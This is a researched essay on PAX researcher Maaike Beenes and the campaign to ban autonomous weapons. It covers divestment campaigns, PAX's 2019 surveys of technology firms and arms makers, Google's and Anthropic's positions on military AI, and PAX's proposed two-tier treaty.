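# Maaike Beenes, PAX and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

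## Maaike Beenes's work at PAX and the earlier weapons bans

Maaike Beenes is a disarmament researcher and campaigner who became known for her work at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in Utrecht. She specialises in identifying which banks, insurers and pension funds finance weapons manufacturers, and what might persuade them to stop. PAX, formerly Pax Christi, worked for the treaties that ban cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In 2013 it helped to found Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition took much of its method from the campaigns for the earlier bans.

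An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without further human approval. According to PAX's *Killer Robots* page, the user therefore does not know exactly where or when the attack will happen. Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the system, limits its targets and where and when it acts, and can be held accountable for the result.

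The campaign belongs to a tradition that its members call humanitarian disarmament. They seek to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, through treaties that civil society and willing states drive. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Rafferty and Zwijnenburg, 2019) puts the security of individuals ahead of the security of states. This approach differs from pacifism. Foundation Max van der Stoel's *Peace & Defence (I)* explains that PAX regards armed forces as crucial to security and seeks bans on weapons that usually hit many civilians.

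### Beenes's record

When PAX made Miriam Struyk its director of programmes, it wrote that she had played a leading role in creating the cluster munitions treaty, and that she had set up PAX's humanitarian disarmament department and led it for about ten years. Beenes joined this work as a researcher on investment. Her undated biography on the website of Don't Bank on the Bomb, a divestment campaign run by PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), describes her research on the financing of nuclear weapons and cluster munitions, and her work with campaigners around the world to hold investors to account. She also took part in the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on behalf of PAX and ICAN. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

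Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Copyright* page credits Beenes and Susi Snyder with the campaign's 2018 report, and Beenes alone with *Beyond the Bomb* (2019), on the exclusion of nuclear weapon producers. She was also a principal author of the December 2018 survey on cluster munitions, which Stop Explosive Investments, the campaign behind it, lists as the ninth and last edition. The survey names producers, traces who finances them, and sorts financial institutions into a "Hall of Shame" for investors, a "Hall of Fame" for those with complete exclusion policies, and a list of runners-up whose policies have gaps.

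Beenes's main link to autonomous weapons in the public record is a 2019 survey of technology companies that she co-wrote. Her colleagues speak for PAX at the UN talks in Geneva. Daan Kayser leads PAX's project on autonomous weapons, and Roos Boer delivered a statement in Geneva for the whole coalition. PAX published the statement under the title *Machines mogen niet beslissen over leven en dood* ("Machines must not decide over life and death").

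### How campaigners win a ban

Campaigns for humanitarian bans start with evidence of harm. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces the landmine campaign back to 1989, when a British aid specialist founded the Mines Advisory Group in response to the suffering that mines caused in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Campaigners went on to count victims, amputees, lost farmland and the load on public health services. This shifted the argument from the weapon's military usefulness to the harm it does to civilians, often years after the war. The same approach could be applied to cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area as large as a football stadium. Many of these fail to explode and remain dangerous, as mines do. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had no daily casualty figures, so they turned to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and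 to medical data on radiation.

Six organisations formed the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 with one simple demand, a total ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross preferred mines that would destroy themselves after a time, and it endorsed a ban only in 1994. The coalition stayed together after the landmine treaty took effect in 1999, and in 2003 its steering committee, joined by PAX, became the leadership of the Cluster Munition Coalition. Human Rights Watch also opposed a ban on cluster munitions at first, arguing that many users were not yet applying the existing rules properly. ICAN began in 2007 with ordinary anti-war slogans and took up the humanitarian argument from 2010, as veterans of the cluster munitions campaign became free to join it.

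The coalition also needs governments willing to lead. Canada led on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Both moved the negotiations out of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, to forums where no single state could block a text. The nuclear treaty came from a UN conference in New York in 2017, while the nuclear powers were deadlocked in other forums. The drawback of this route is that a treaty binds only the states that join, and the heaviest users and producers tend to stay away.

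Weapons bans can have large effects in the states that join them. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, reports that 94 parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and 32 have finished clearing their land. To influence everyone else, campaigners rely on stigma. They hope a weapon will become embarrassing to use, make or finance once most states have outlawed it. In *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) note that an average of about 150 states had backed a yearly UN resolution condemning the use of cluster munitions, although only 120 had signed or joined the convention banning them.

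Divestment, the withdrawal of investment from companies that make an unacceptable weapon, turns that stigma into a financial cost. The cluster munitions convention also gives campaigners a legal argument for divestment, because it forbids members to assist anyone in producing the weapon. By late 2018, 35 states had declared that financing a producer counts as assistance. Eleven, including the Netherlands, had passed laws against such investments.

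In May 2017 the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Billions $ invested in producers of globally banned cluster bombs* (2017) put investment in these producers at $31 billion from 166 institutions, $3 billion more than a year earlier. Beenes called the increase "unacceptable" but welcomed an announcement by Textron, an American producer, that it would stop making cluster munitions, and she promised to check that it did. By December 2018 Textron and another American company, Orbital ATK, had declared that they no longer made them, and the total had fallen to $8.7 billion from 88 institutions. Most of that fall came from taking the two companies off the list, so it does not mean that half the investors had changed their minds. Beenes and Uiterwaal credit financial pressure with at least part of the companies' decision, but this is PAX's assessment of its own campaign, and the companies may have had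 other reasons to stop.

They also see the convention's influence in the fact that only 7 of the 88 investors had headquarters in member states. But this is partly because investors often invest in companies from their own country. The six producers in the 2017 edition were Chinese, South Korean and American, as were 142 of that year's 166 investors, and none of the three countries has joined the convention. The spread of exclusion policies is better evidence. The number of institutions with a full or partial policy rose from 88 to 110 between the two editions, and they included global banks such as HSBC as well as small ethical funds.

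### ABP and the nuclear treaty

The Dutch pension fund ABP, which serves government and education workers, is an example of how a treaty can influence an investor. PAX complained that the fund held nearly €1 billion in companies involved in making nuclear weapons, and it cited a 2014 television survey in which more than 60% of ABP's participants had "issues" with such holdings. The fund's spokesman told IPE, a pensions magazine, that the exposure was not deliberate. PAX pressed the fund for years by attending its meetings for pensioners, joining the board's talks with civil society on a new sustainability policy, and publishing the holdings in Don't Bank on the Bomb.

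In January 2018, half a year after states adopted the TPNW, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP announced that it would exclude nuclear weapon producers. Its exclusion policy still sets the same four conditions for excluding a product: the product by definition harms people, ABP cannot change that by using its influence as an investor, the product's disappearance would have no adverse effects, and a worldwide treaty aims to eliminate it. Nuclear weapons met the last condition once the TPNW was adopted in 2017, and according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *ABP (the Netherlands)* profile, the fund named the new treaty as a key factor. ABP acted even though the Dutch government rejected the ban and had not signed the treaty. PAX's *Nuclear Disarmament* page still urges the government to sign.

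ABP planned to sell €3.3 billion of tobacco and nuclear holdings, under 1% of its €405 billion portfolio, within a year, The Irish Times reported in *Europe's largest pension fund to drop tobacco and nuclear weapons investments*. In January 2019 it confirmed that it had sold the nuclear holdings, and its exclusion list that June included Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. When an investor sells shares, someone else buys them, so the sale took little or nothing directly from the companies. Its value to campaigners was as an example, and Snyder, then head of PAX's nuclear disarmament programme, told Don't Bank on the Bomb that other institutions should follow it.

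However, the ABP case shows why divestment cannot substitute for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. No such treaty exists, and until one does, a fund that applies these four conditions has no basis in them for excluding the makers.

### Where the model strains

Stop Killer Robots began without several of these ingredients. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded a committee to press for limits on robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross at first dismissed the subject as too close to science fiction. Article 36, an organisation founded by two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign, called for a ban in March 2012. That November seven organisations, including PAX, met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Within days Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case for a ban. The coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013,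 with a "friendly" robot handing out stickers in Parliament Square. According to PAX, it now has more than 200 member organisations in over 60 countries.

Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had included victims' perspectives, which was impossible with weapons nobody had yet used. The coalition also had no state to take the leading role that Canada and Norway had played in earlier bans. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen conclude that campaigners chose a humanitarian ban largely because it suited their existing skills and contacts, even though it fit political realities poorly. This explains the choice of method better than it counts against the aim, since campaigners can choose a familiar method and still be right about the problem.

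Campaigners reply that their aim is prevention, and that the gap in evidence is closing anyway. PAX cites the Kargu, an armed drone. According to a UN report, forces in Libya used it after programming it to attack without a data link to its operator. The International Human Rights Clinic points to Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza as a warning of what is coming. These systems are software that proposes targets or attacks to a person who formally decides. Both examples are closer to the evidence campaigners need than what they had in 2013. But the passage PAX quotes describes how the drone was set up and doesn't identify anyone it killed, and a decision-support system is by definition not an autonomous weapon system. Neither example provides a count of people maimed by the weapon, which campaigners had for landmines.

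The nuclear treaty has a different weakness. It has been in force since 2021 and more than half the world's states support it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and all of them are modernising their arsenals. Campaigners answer that the treaty works even without those states, through investors like ABP, but that has become harder to argue. PAX's *ING and Aegon continue to invest in nuclear weapons companies* summarises the 2026 edition of Don't Bank on the Bomb, which counts 301 institutions with substantial investments in 25 nuclear weapons companies, up from 260 the year before. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds and provided nearly $300 billion in loans and other services.

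The rise in the number of investors was the first in years. In a message to campaigners, which Thomas (2026) forwarded to a mailing list in *New Don't Bank on the Bomb shows an increased number of investors*, PAX's Alejandra Muñoz blames record military spending and a coordinated push by arms producers and officials, some of whom press investors to drop their ethical restrictions. She replies that nuclear weapons are as indiscriminate as before and that a tense period calls for stricter standards. ABP has kept its exclusion, though its asset manager, APG, never shunned the arms industry as a whole. In *APG's Wuijster reflects on investing more in defence*, APG's chief executive says that it could do "a bit more" in the sector over the next five years.

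States are also leaving the older treaties. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention in 2025. Ukraine suspended its operation of the landmine treaty in July 2025, which the Harvard guide calls unlawful. All six states cited national security.

Campaigners reply in part that a ban keeps a harmful weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This argument is weak for countries bordering Russia, because Russia never joined either treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would meet the same objection. The campaigners' other arguments are stronger. Mines remain dangerous for decades and mostly hurt civilians. PAX's *The law of war under pressure* gives 6,279 victims in 2024, nine in ten of them civilians. PAX condemns Russia's use of mines but denies that it justifies use by Ukraine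 or its allies, since a rule that excuses friends soon stops restraining anyone. PAX and the Red Cross took that message to the Dutch parliament, where PAX asked the Netherlands to commit fully to all three treaties and to put diplomatic pressure on states that abandon or violate the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch remembers older campaigners telling her that such setbacks come in waves. History gives this view some support, since states negotiated the cluster munitions ban in the years after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

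## The 2019 survey of technology companies

In August 2019 PAX's survey *Don't be evil?*, named after a former Google motto, graded fifty technology companies on whether they had ruled out helping to build autonomous weapons. Frank Slijper, who led PAX's work on the arms trade, was the lead author and wrote it with Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Beenes. The method resembles that of Beenes's divestment research, but her cluster munitions survey named the makers of a known weapon, while many of the technology companies sold general-purpose products such as chips, cloud storage and facial recognition. Their grades therefore depended largely on what they were willing to promise.

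### Why PAX turned to technology companies

Most progress in AI comes from companies that work mainly for civilian customers, and armed forces want to use it. *Don't Be Evil* (Kayser and Beck, Clingendael Spectator, 2019) gives the example of the HoloLens, augmented-reality goggles that Microsoft designed for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018 the press reported that Microsoft had won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 headsets for training and combat. Some Microsoft employees protested in an open letter.

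Google employees had already shown that such protests could work. In 2018 it emerged that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that uses AI to interpret video. Kayser and Beck thought this could become a basis for automatic targeting. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the project. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

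Kayser and Beck ask each company to commit publicly not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, to write that commitment into a policy, and to let employees know what they are working on and discuss their concerns. They say that, to help enforce the policy, an ethics committee should assess every new project and the company should consider the possible uses of everything it develops. Its contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms makers, should forbid use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* also encourages employees to raise the subject at work. It does not ask companies to give up military work, and accepts that armed forces can use AI for navigation, refuelling, or take-off and landing without raising the same problem.

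### How PAX graded the companies

The fifty companies came from twelve countries, and each worked in at least one of six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous or swarming aircraft, and ground robots. PAX sent each one a short questionnaire about its activities and policies and combined the answers with its own research.

PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* graded 50 companies on whether they developed technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether they worked on relevant military projects, and whether they had committed not to contribute to the weapons. A company that met the first two criteria but had made no commitment was rated "high concern". To be rated "best practice", a company had to commit clearly to ensuring that nobody would use its technology to develop or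 produce such weapons. PAX rated 7 companies "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern".

At least eleven companies answered the survey: the seven with the best grade, plus Airobotics, IBM, Percepto and Siemens. This count is based on the replies in PAX's release and in the company profiles in *New Report* (Gronlund, 2019), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI.

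PAX graded AerialX, a Canadian company, a high concern. AerialX makes the DroneBullet, a small drone that looks like a miniature missile and destroys other drones by crashing into them. PAX considered the technology relevant because the drone can fly for ten minutes at up to 200 km/h and its machine-vision system can identify, track and attack a target from an approved set without help. AerialX was also doing relevant military work, adapting the drone into a loitering munition with a warhead. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to strike. The company did not answer PAX's repeated requests to define its position, so PAX had no commitment to weigh against the other two findings.

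Kayser and Beck argue that the same system could work with a different library of targets. The worry is reasonable, and the planned warhead makes it more concrete. But the evidence concerns a drone that hunts other drones, and the grade does not show that AerialX was building a weapon to hunt people.

A company's reply to PAX could affect its grade as much as its products could. According to Gronlund, PAX rated companies "medium concern" if they did military work but told PAX they were not developing autonomous weapons, or if they had no known military work but had not replied. IBM, which had a long record of military contracts and replied, therefore received the same grade as Apple, for which Gronlund lists no military project. The grade alone does not distinguish between these two situations.

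The survey is good evidence of what companies had said in public and which military contracts outsiders could find. It is much weaker on secret work, and this probably affects the comparison between countries. Thirteen of the 21 companies graded as a high concern were American. Seven of the nine Chinese companies received a medium grade, and Gronlund lists no military or security project for any of them. The other two, SenseTime and Yitu, were graded as a high concern, and the projects listed for them are police work. American companies often announce their defence contracts, while Chinese companies' work for the army is harder to see from abroad, so the medium grades may partly reflect what PAX could not find.

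A questionnaire could not establish what customers would later do with a chip or an image-recognition program, or whether a company kept its word. VisionLabs, a Russian company, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals under its principles. PAX wanted safeguards of this kind, but these accounts of them come from the companies themselves.

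### The arms makers

In November 2019, *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) applied almost the same method to fifty arms makers. Slijper chose companies that had large military sales or supplied products relevant to autonomy. Since all of them did military work, he asked whether they worked on increasingly autonomous weapons. Beenes did not write this report, but Slijper thanks her for her help.

The results were worse, with four companies showing best practice, 16 rated a medium concern and 30 a high concern. A company was rated a high concern if it worked on relevant weapons, appeared to have no policy and gave no meaningful answer. This group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon of the United States, AVIC of China, Elbit of Israel and Rostec of Russia.

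Slijper was most worried about loitering munitions. One of his two main examples was the Kargu, whose Turkish maker, STM, advertised that it could attack autonomously once a user had entered the target's coordinates. A person still chose the place in that mode, but STM was also adding facial recognition, which would bring the drone closer to choosing its own victim. The Mini Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, was the stronger example. It had a range of 100 km and could stay in the air for two hours, and its maker described it as waiting for a target to appear and then destroying it within seconds. This made it much closer to a weapon whose user does not know exactly when or where it will strike.

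The replies Slijper received show how much a policy depends on its wording. Arquus, a French maker of armoured vehicles owned by Volvo, said that a weapon should always be under meaningful human control and should never open fire autonomously. BAE Systems supported its customers' view that there must be "human input over the use of force", which could mean anything from approving each attack to switching the weapon on. ST Engineering of Singapore said that it complied with national law, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had signed, which ruled out very little because there was no treaty on autonomous weapons.

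Slijper asked arms makers to take the same basic steps as technology companies while states worked on new law: make a public commitment, set a clear policy and hold open discussions with staff. Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, drew a similar conclusion from the technology survey. Without an international agreement, more of the burden falls on executives, who disagree about what to refuse.

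### What happened to Google's promise

Google was the best-known success in the 2019 survey, but in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles, less than seven years after making it. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the new approach in a company blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

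No law had required the pledge, so Google could withdraw it without anyone's permission, including that of the employees who had pushed for it in 2018. The pledge kept Google out of some work while it lasted, but the work continued. PAX's survey listed two other American companies, Anduril and Clarifai, as involved in Project Maven in 2019, the year after Google decided to leave.

Google's written promise still had some value, because employees and campaigners could hold the company to it, and Google had to explain its removal publicly. But the best grade in the survey only recorded a company's position in 2019, and PAX could not make a company keep that position.

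### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The assurance on weapons was close to the contract clause that PAX had recommended in 2019. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

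In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

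Google gave up its limit voluntarily, while Anthropic was punished for keeping its own. If a company follows PAX's advice and asks for such a clause, its largest potential customer may now punish it. The California ruling offers some protection, but a company relying on it may face months of litigation and could still lose under another statute.

In March 2026 PAX objected that the debate had been left to technology companies and the US Secretary of War, as the defence secretary is now known. It still wants states to settle the matter by treaty rather than leave it to companies, even responsible ones.

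### Should companies set the limits at all?

Many people in the industry think companies should not restrict what an elected government does with their products. They argue that voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a government, so a supplier with a veto over military operations would have a power nobody gave it. The appeals court's concern about Anthropic's influence over its models is a narrower version of this objection, since an army has to know that its tools will work when it needs them.

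Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, defends wide military use mainly by pointing to America's rivals. His company sells data-analysis software to the US military, and PAX graded it a high concern in 2019. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in March, Karp suggested that Silicon Valley companies should agree among themselves what they will and will not do. But he distinguished domestic agencies from the Department of Defense, for which he supports "wide license". He argued that China, Russia and Iran will build these weapons anyway and use them against Americans. A manifesto that Fortune (2026) covered in April extends the argument to employees, saying that companies should build AI weapons and not give in to protesters, because adversaries will not stop to debate the matter. Karp has also warned the industry that it risks nationalisation if it both threatens white-collar jobs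 and fails the military, according to Fortune (2026).

Karp has an obvious commercial interest in this position, though that doesn't make it wrong. The democratic argument is the stronger part of the case, and it is a good reason not to let a few executives decide how a country fights. But it supports having a legislature set the rules at least as well as it supports letting a defence department decide for itself. And if a company declines a contract, the government can look for another supplier. That option is less useful when only two or three companies make the best models, and the worry about private power is most serious then.

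The argument about rivals doesn't settle who should set the limits, because if it is right, it counts against restraint by Congress or the Pentagon as much as restraint by Anthropic. Karp told his interviewer that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build the weapons. He therefore objects to limits that bind only one side, and a company's policy cannot bind those countries.

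## The treaty PAX proposes and the case for it

PAX wants a treaty partly because a company can drop its own limits whenever it likes, as Google did. Its proposal follows the Stop Killer Robots policy, which PAX helped to write. The treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Kayser (2023) outlines the proposal briefly in *Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary and feasible*. PAX's 2021 brief for the Dutch debate, *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), has more detail on the rules.

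### What the treaty would cover

The treaty would apply to all autonomous weapons, but not to weapons for which a person must approve each target, even if software found the target.

States define autonomous weapons differently, and some critics say nobody can define them. The choice of definition affects what a ban would cover. The Dutch government's policy at the time of the brief described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could learn, write its own rules of conduct and escape human control. PAX objected that no army would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave many undesirable weapons legal. It prefers the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Kayser adds that states normally settle definitions during negotiations, and that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no definition.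 This is a good reason not to delay talks, but states could still agree on a definition that covers very few weapons.

The treaty would ban weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Kayser's test is whether users can predict what an attack will do to the target and anything near it, keep those effects under control, and explain them afterwards. A weapon that used machine learning to change critical settings during a mission would fail this test. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if their users understand them well.

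Armies could use other autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Users would need to understand the weapon and the place where it operates, and have enough time to make a considered decision. They would have to limit the types of target, the area, how long the weapon stays active, and the delay between their legal judgement and the attack. PAX lists the ability to intervene after launch only as a possible safeguard, so a weapon could be legal even if it lost contact with its operator. Users would need more control in a city than on the open sea. PAX gives no figures for these limits, so a lot would depend on how strictly states read the word "predict".

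The ICRC wants much the same treaty. In its position paper, the ICRC (2022) also proposes limiting the scale of use and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. It does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, as its representative Gisel stressed in Al-Monitor (2026).

### How newer technology weakens control

Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for years without much controversy. The Goalkeeper and Phalanx air defence guns fire automatically at incoming projectiles. Their users are close by, can switch them off, and know roughly where they will fire and at what. In *Increasing complexity*, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) examine how that knowledge changes when weapons use machine learning, recognise many kinds of target or operate in swarms.

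Machine learning makes it harder to know what will trigger an attack. Developers train a system on examples and often cannot tell which features it has picked up. One program that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Kayser and Pletsch would therefore keep generative AI out of targeting, along with "black-box" systems, which nobody can sufficiently understand. They also suggest prohibiting weapons from learning during a mission.

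This may be the most demanding rule in the proposal. Modern image recognition relies heavily on neural networks whose workings even their designers cannot fully explain, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude most of it. But Kayser and Pletsch also compare the user to a driver, who needs to know how the car will respond, not how the engine works. Thorough testing might give a soldier that kind of understanding, at least in conditions like those tested.

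Automatic target recognition compares sensor data with a target profile, the set of conditions that triggers an attack. A system looking for tanks matches a pattern that tanks usually produce, but other objects may produce it too. Newer weapons can carry a library of profiles, and a user who doesn't narrow the list may have little idea what the weapon will attack. War zones also contain things the developers did not expect, such as civilians collecting scrap metal from a wrecked tank. Enemies also try to fool the software. In one test, marines escaped detection by hiding in boxes and doing somersaults. Kayser and Pletsch want narrow profiles that stay fixed during a mission unless a person approves a change.

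Drones in a swarm share data and divide up the work. A single user may have to make many legal judgements in a short time, and a fault in one drone can spread to the others. Some swarms also behave in ways that nobody programmed into any one drone. Armies value this because it lets a swarm adapt, but it makes the result harder to predict. Kayser and Pletsch would let users cap the number of drones and targets, and would ban swarms that remain unpredictable. When they wrote, most of the "swarms" in public demonstrations were under remote control or following a set route, so these rules were partly for weapons that did not exist yet.

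### The ethical argument

Kayser argues that leaving a life-and-death decision to an algorithm violates human dignity, because it reduces a person to data points and removes human moral judgement from the decision to kill. This argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, since they don't get frightened, tired or vengeful. If he is right and machines would make fewer mistakes, a ban would protect some people's dignity but lead to other people's deaths.

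In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust promises about precision but weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people chose or approved most of the targets in those wars.

A better reply is that hitting a target accurately is different from judging who may be a target. A person can be a lawful target one minute and protected the next, after surrendering or being wounded. A radar station's status changes much less often. This supports PAX's decision to treat people differently from objects, against which armies could still use precise autonomous weapons.

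Kayser and Pletsch also raise bias as a problem. They cite research in which facial recognition software had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. That research dates from 2018, though, and arguments based on error rates weaken as software improves.

### The legal argument

The law of war requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. In Kayser's view, users can hardly fulfil these duties if they do not know where, when or what their weapon will strike.

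Governments that see no need for a treaty reply that existing law already covers this, since no army may use a weapon that it cannot direct at a military target. PAX answers that states disagree about how much human control the law requires, and that a treaty could settle the question. PAX's best evidence that general rules may not be enough is that they should have stopped the use of landmines and cluster munitions, yet armies used both for decades until states banned them by name.

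PAX overstates its case when it says that existing law regulates only the use of weapons in wartime and not their development. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check, while they are still developing a new weapon, whether it would be lawful. But each state carries out its own review and few publish the results, so a treaty could still add a common standard.

### The security argument

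Kayser expects unregulated autonomous weapons to make war more likely. Governments would resort to force more easily, rivals would race to build the weapons, and opposing systems might accidentally start or escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Any military advantage would be temporary because the weapons would spread. The ICRC likewise warns that they can be fairly cheap and easy to develop.

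The usual objection is that the major powers will build autonomous weapons anyway, so a treaty would only restrain the states that obey it. Kayser replies that even a treaty without those powers creates a norm that influences them, and that countries can defend themselves against fully autonomous weapons without using any. He also says that weapons under meaningful human control can provide the same military advantage.

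This last claim is too optimistic. Kayser and Pletsch themselves explain that autonomy is useful because it lets a drone keep working without a radio link when the enemy jams communications, and they cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that jamming is pushing both sides in Ukraine to use more AI. Still, the treaty would restrict less than its critics often suggest. It would allow a jammed drone to finish an attack on an armoured vehicle within limits its user had set, but not to seek out and attack soldiers by itself. That restriction would be a real sacrifice for an outnumbered army facing infantry attacks.

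The ICRC (2026) argues for acting early, noting in a paper on the law of war that some of the most effective bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before the weapon was in wide use. The comparison is only partly convincing, because autonomous weapons offer armies far more than blinding lasers did and are already in use.

Verifying a ban would be difficult. PAX suggests a group of international experts and export controls, and compares the task with verifying the chemical weapons treaty, which regulates substances that also have civilian uses. But inspectors can find physical evidence at a chemical plant, while the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one may be a software update. Kayser himself writes that human approval is technically easy to remove. Investigators would have a better chance of detecting some violations after an attack, when they could examine the wreckage,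 but the treaty would give states little assurance that their rivals were not preparing to break it.

### Testing the rules on a loitering munition

The Mini Harpy, one of the loitering munitions that worried Slijper in 2019, searches for radar signals and carries a camera. According to Kayser and Pletsch, an operator watching the video approves each attack, so the treaty would not apply. The maker also advertises a "fully autonomous" mode. It is unclear what that involves, but the treaty would apply if the munition dives at any matching signal without approval.

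It would probably fall outside both bans, because it targets radars rather than people and its user can understand what triggers an attack. Kayser and Pletsch regard the signal of an air defence radar as one of the less worrying target profiles because it is so narrow.

The user would still have to limit the mission. Someone who released the munition over empty desert for twenty minutes, knowing that every radar there was military, could predict the result, but someone who let it search its full range near a city with a civilian airport probably could not. The same weapon could therefore be legal on one mission and illegal on the next, and outsiders would struggle to tell which rules its user had followed. A version that used facial recognition to find and attack people without approval would be illegal everywhere.

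### Why decision-support systems escape

The treaty would not cover software that proposes targets to a person. Kayser and Pletsch describe a demonstration video of Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform in which a commander learns of a possible enemy target and consults a chatbot. The chatbot lists nearby weapons, calculates how long they would take to arrive and suggests courses of action. The commander decides whether to attack, but a VICE journalist remarked that the commander seemed to do little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its answers.

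Speed can also make approval meaningless. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. PAX's conditions for human control, such as understanding the system and having enough time to decide, would be good tests of whether an approval is meaningful. But the proposed treaty would apply them only to users of autonomous weapons, so an army could comply by having an officer click "approve" on targets that nobody had examined.

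In Ukraine, officers use Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, intelligence and public data to mark possible targets on a digital map. The officers then choose a weapon. Palantir claims that its software is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but even if this is true, it doesn't show how carefully officers check the targets the software proposes.

Gaza is the most disputed case. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. In both accounts people made the final decision, but the accounts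 differ on how much they checked first. If the officers are right, their approval was close to a formality, and PAX's treaty still would not have applied. States could extend the treaty to such software, but it would be harder to negotiate because they would have to accept rules on their intelligence work.

### Deaths without an operator

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human operator two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Drones with human pilots later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Ukraine requires a person to make the final choice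 of a human target, but officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. The story relies on Kokhanovskyy's account of a single test, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on July 6, 2026. A drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think nobody was steering it. It was flying in a group of about six drones, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer contained images of the terrain, and the experts said its code showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it looked for propane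 tanks by itself. These findings come from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

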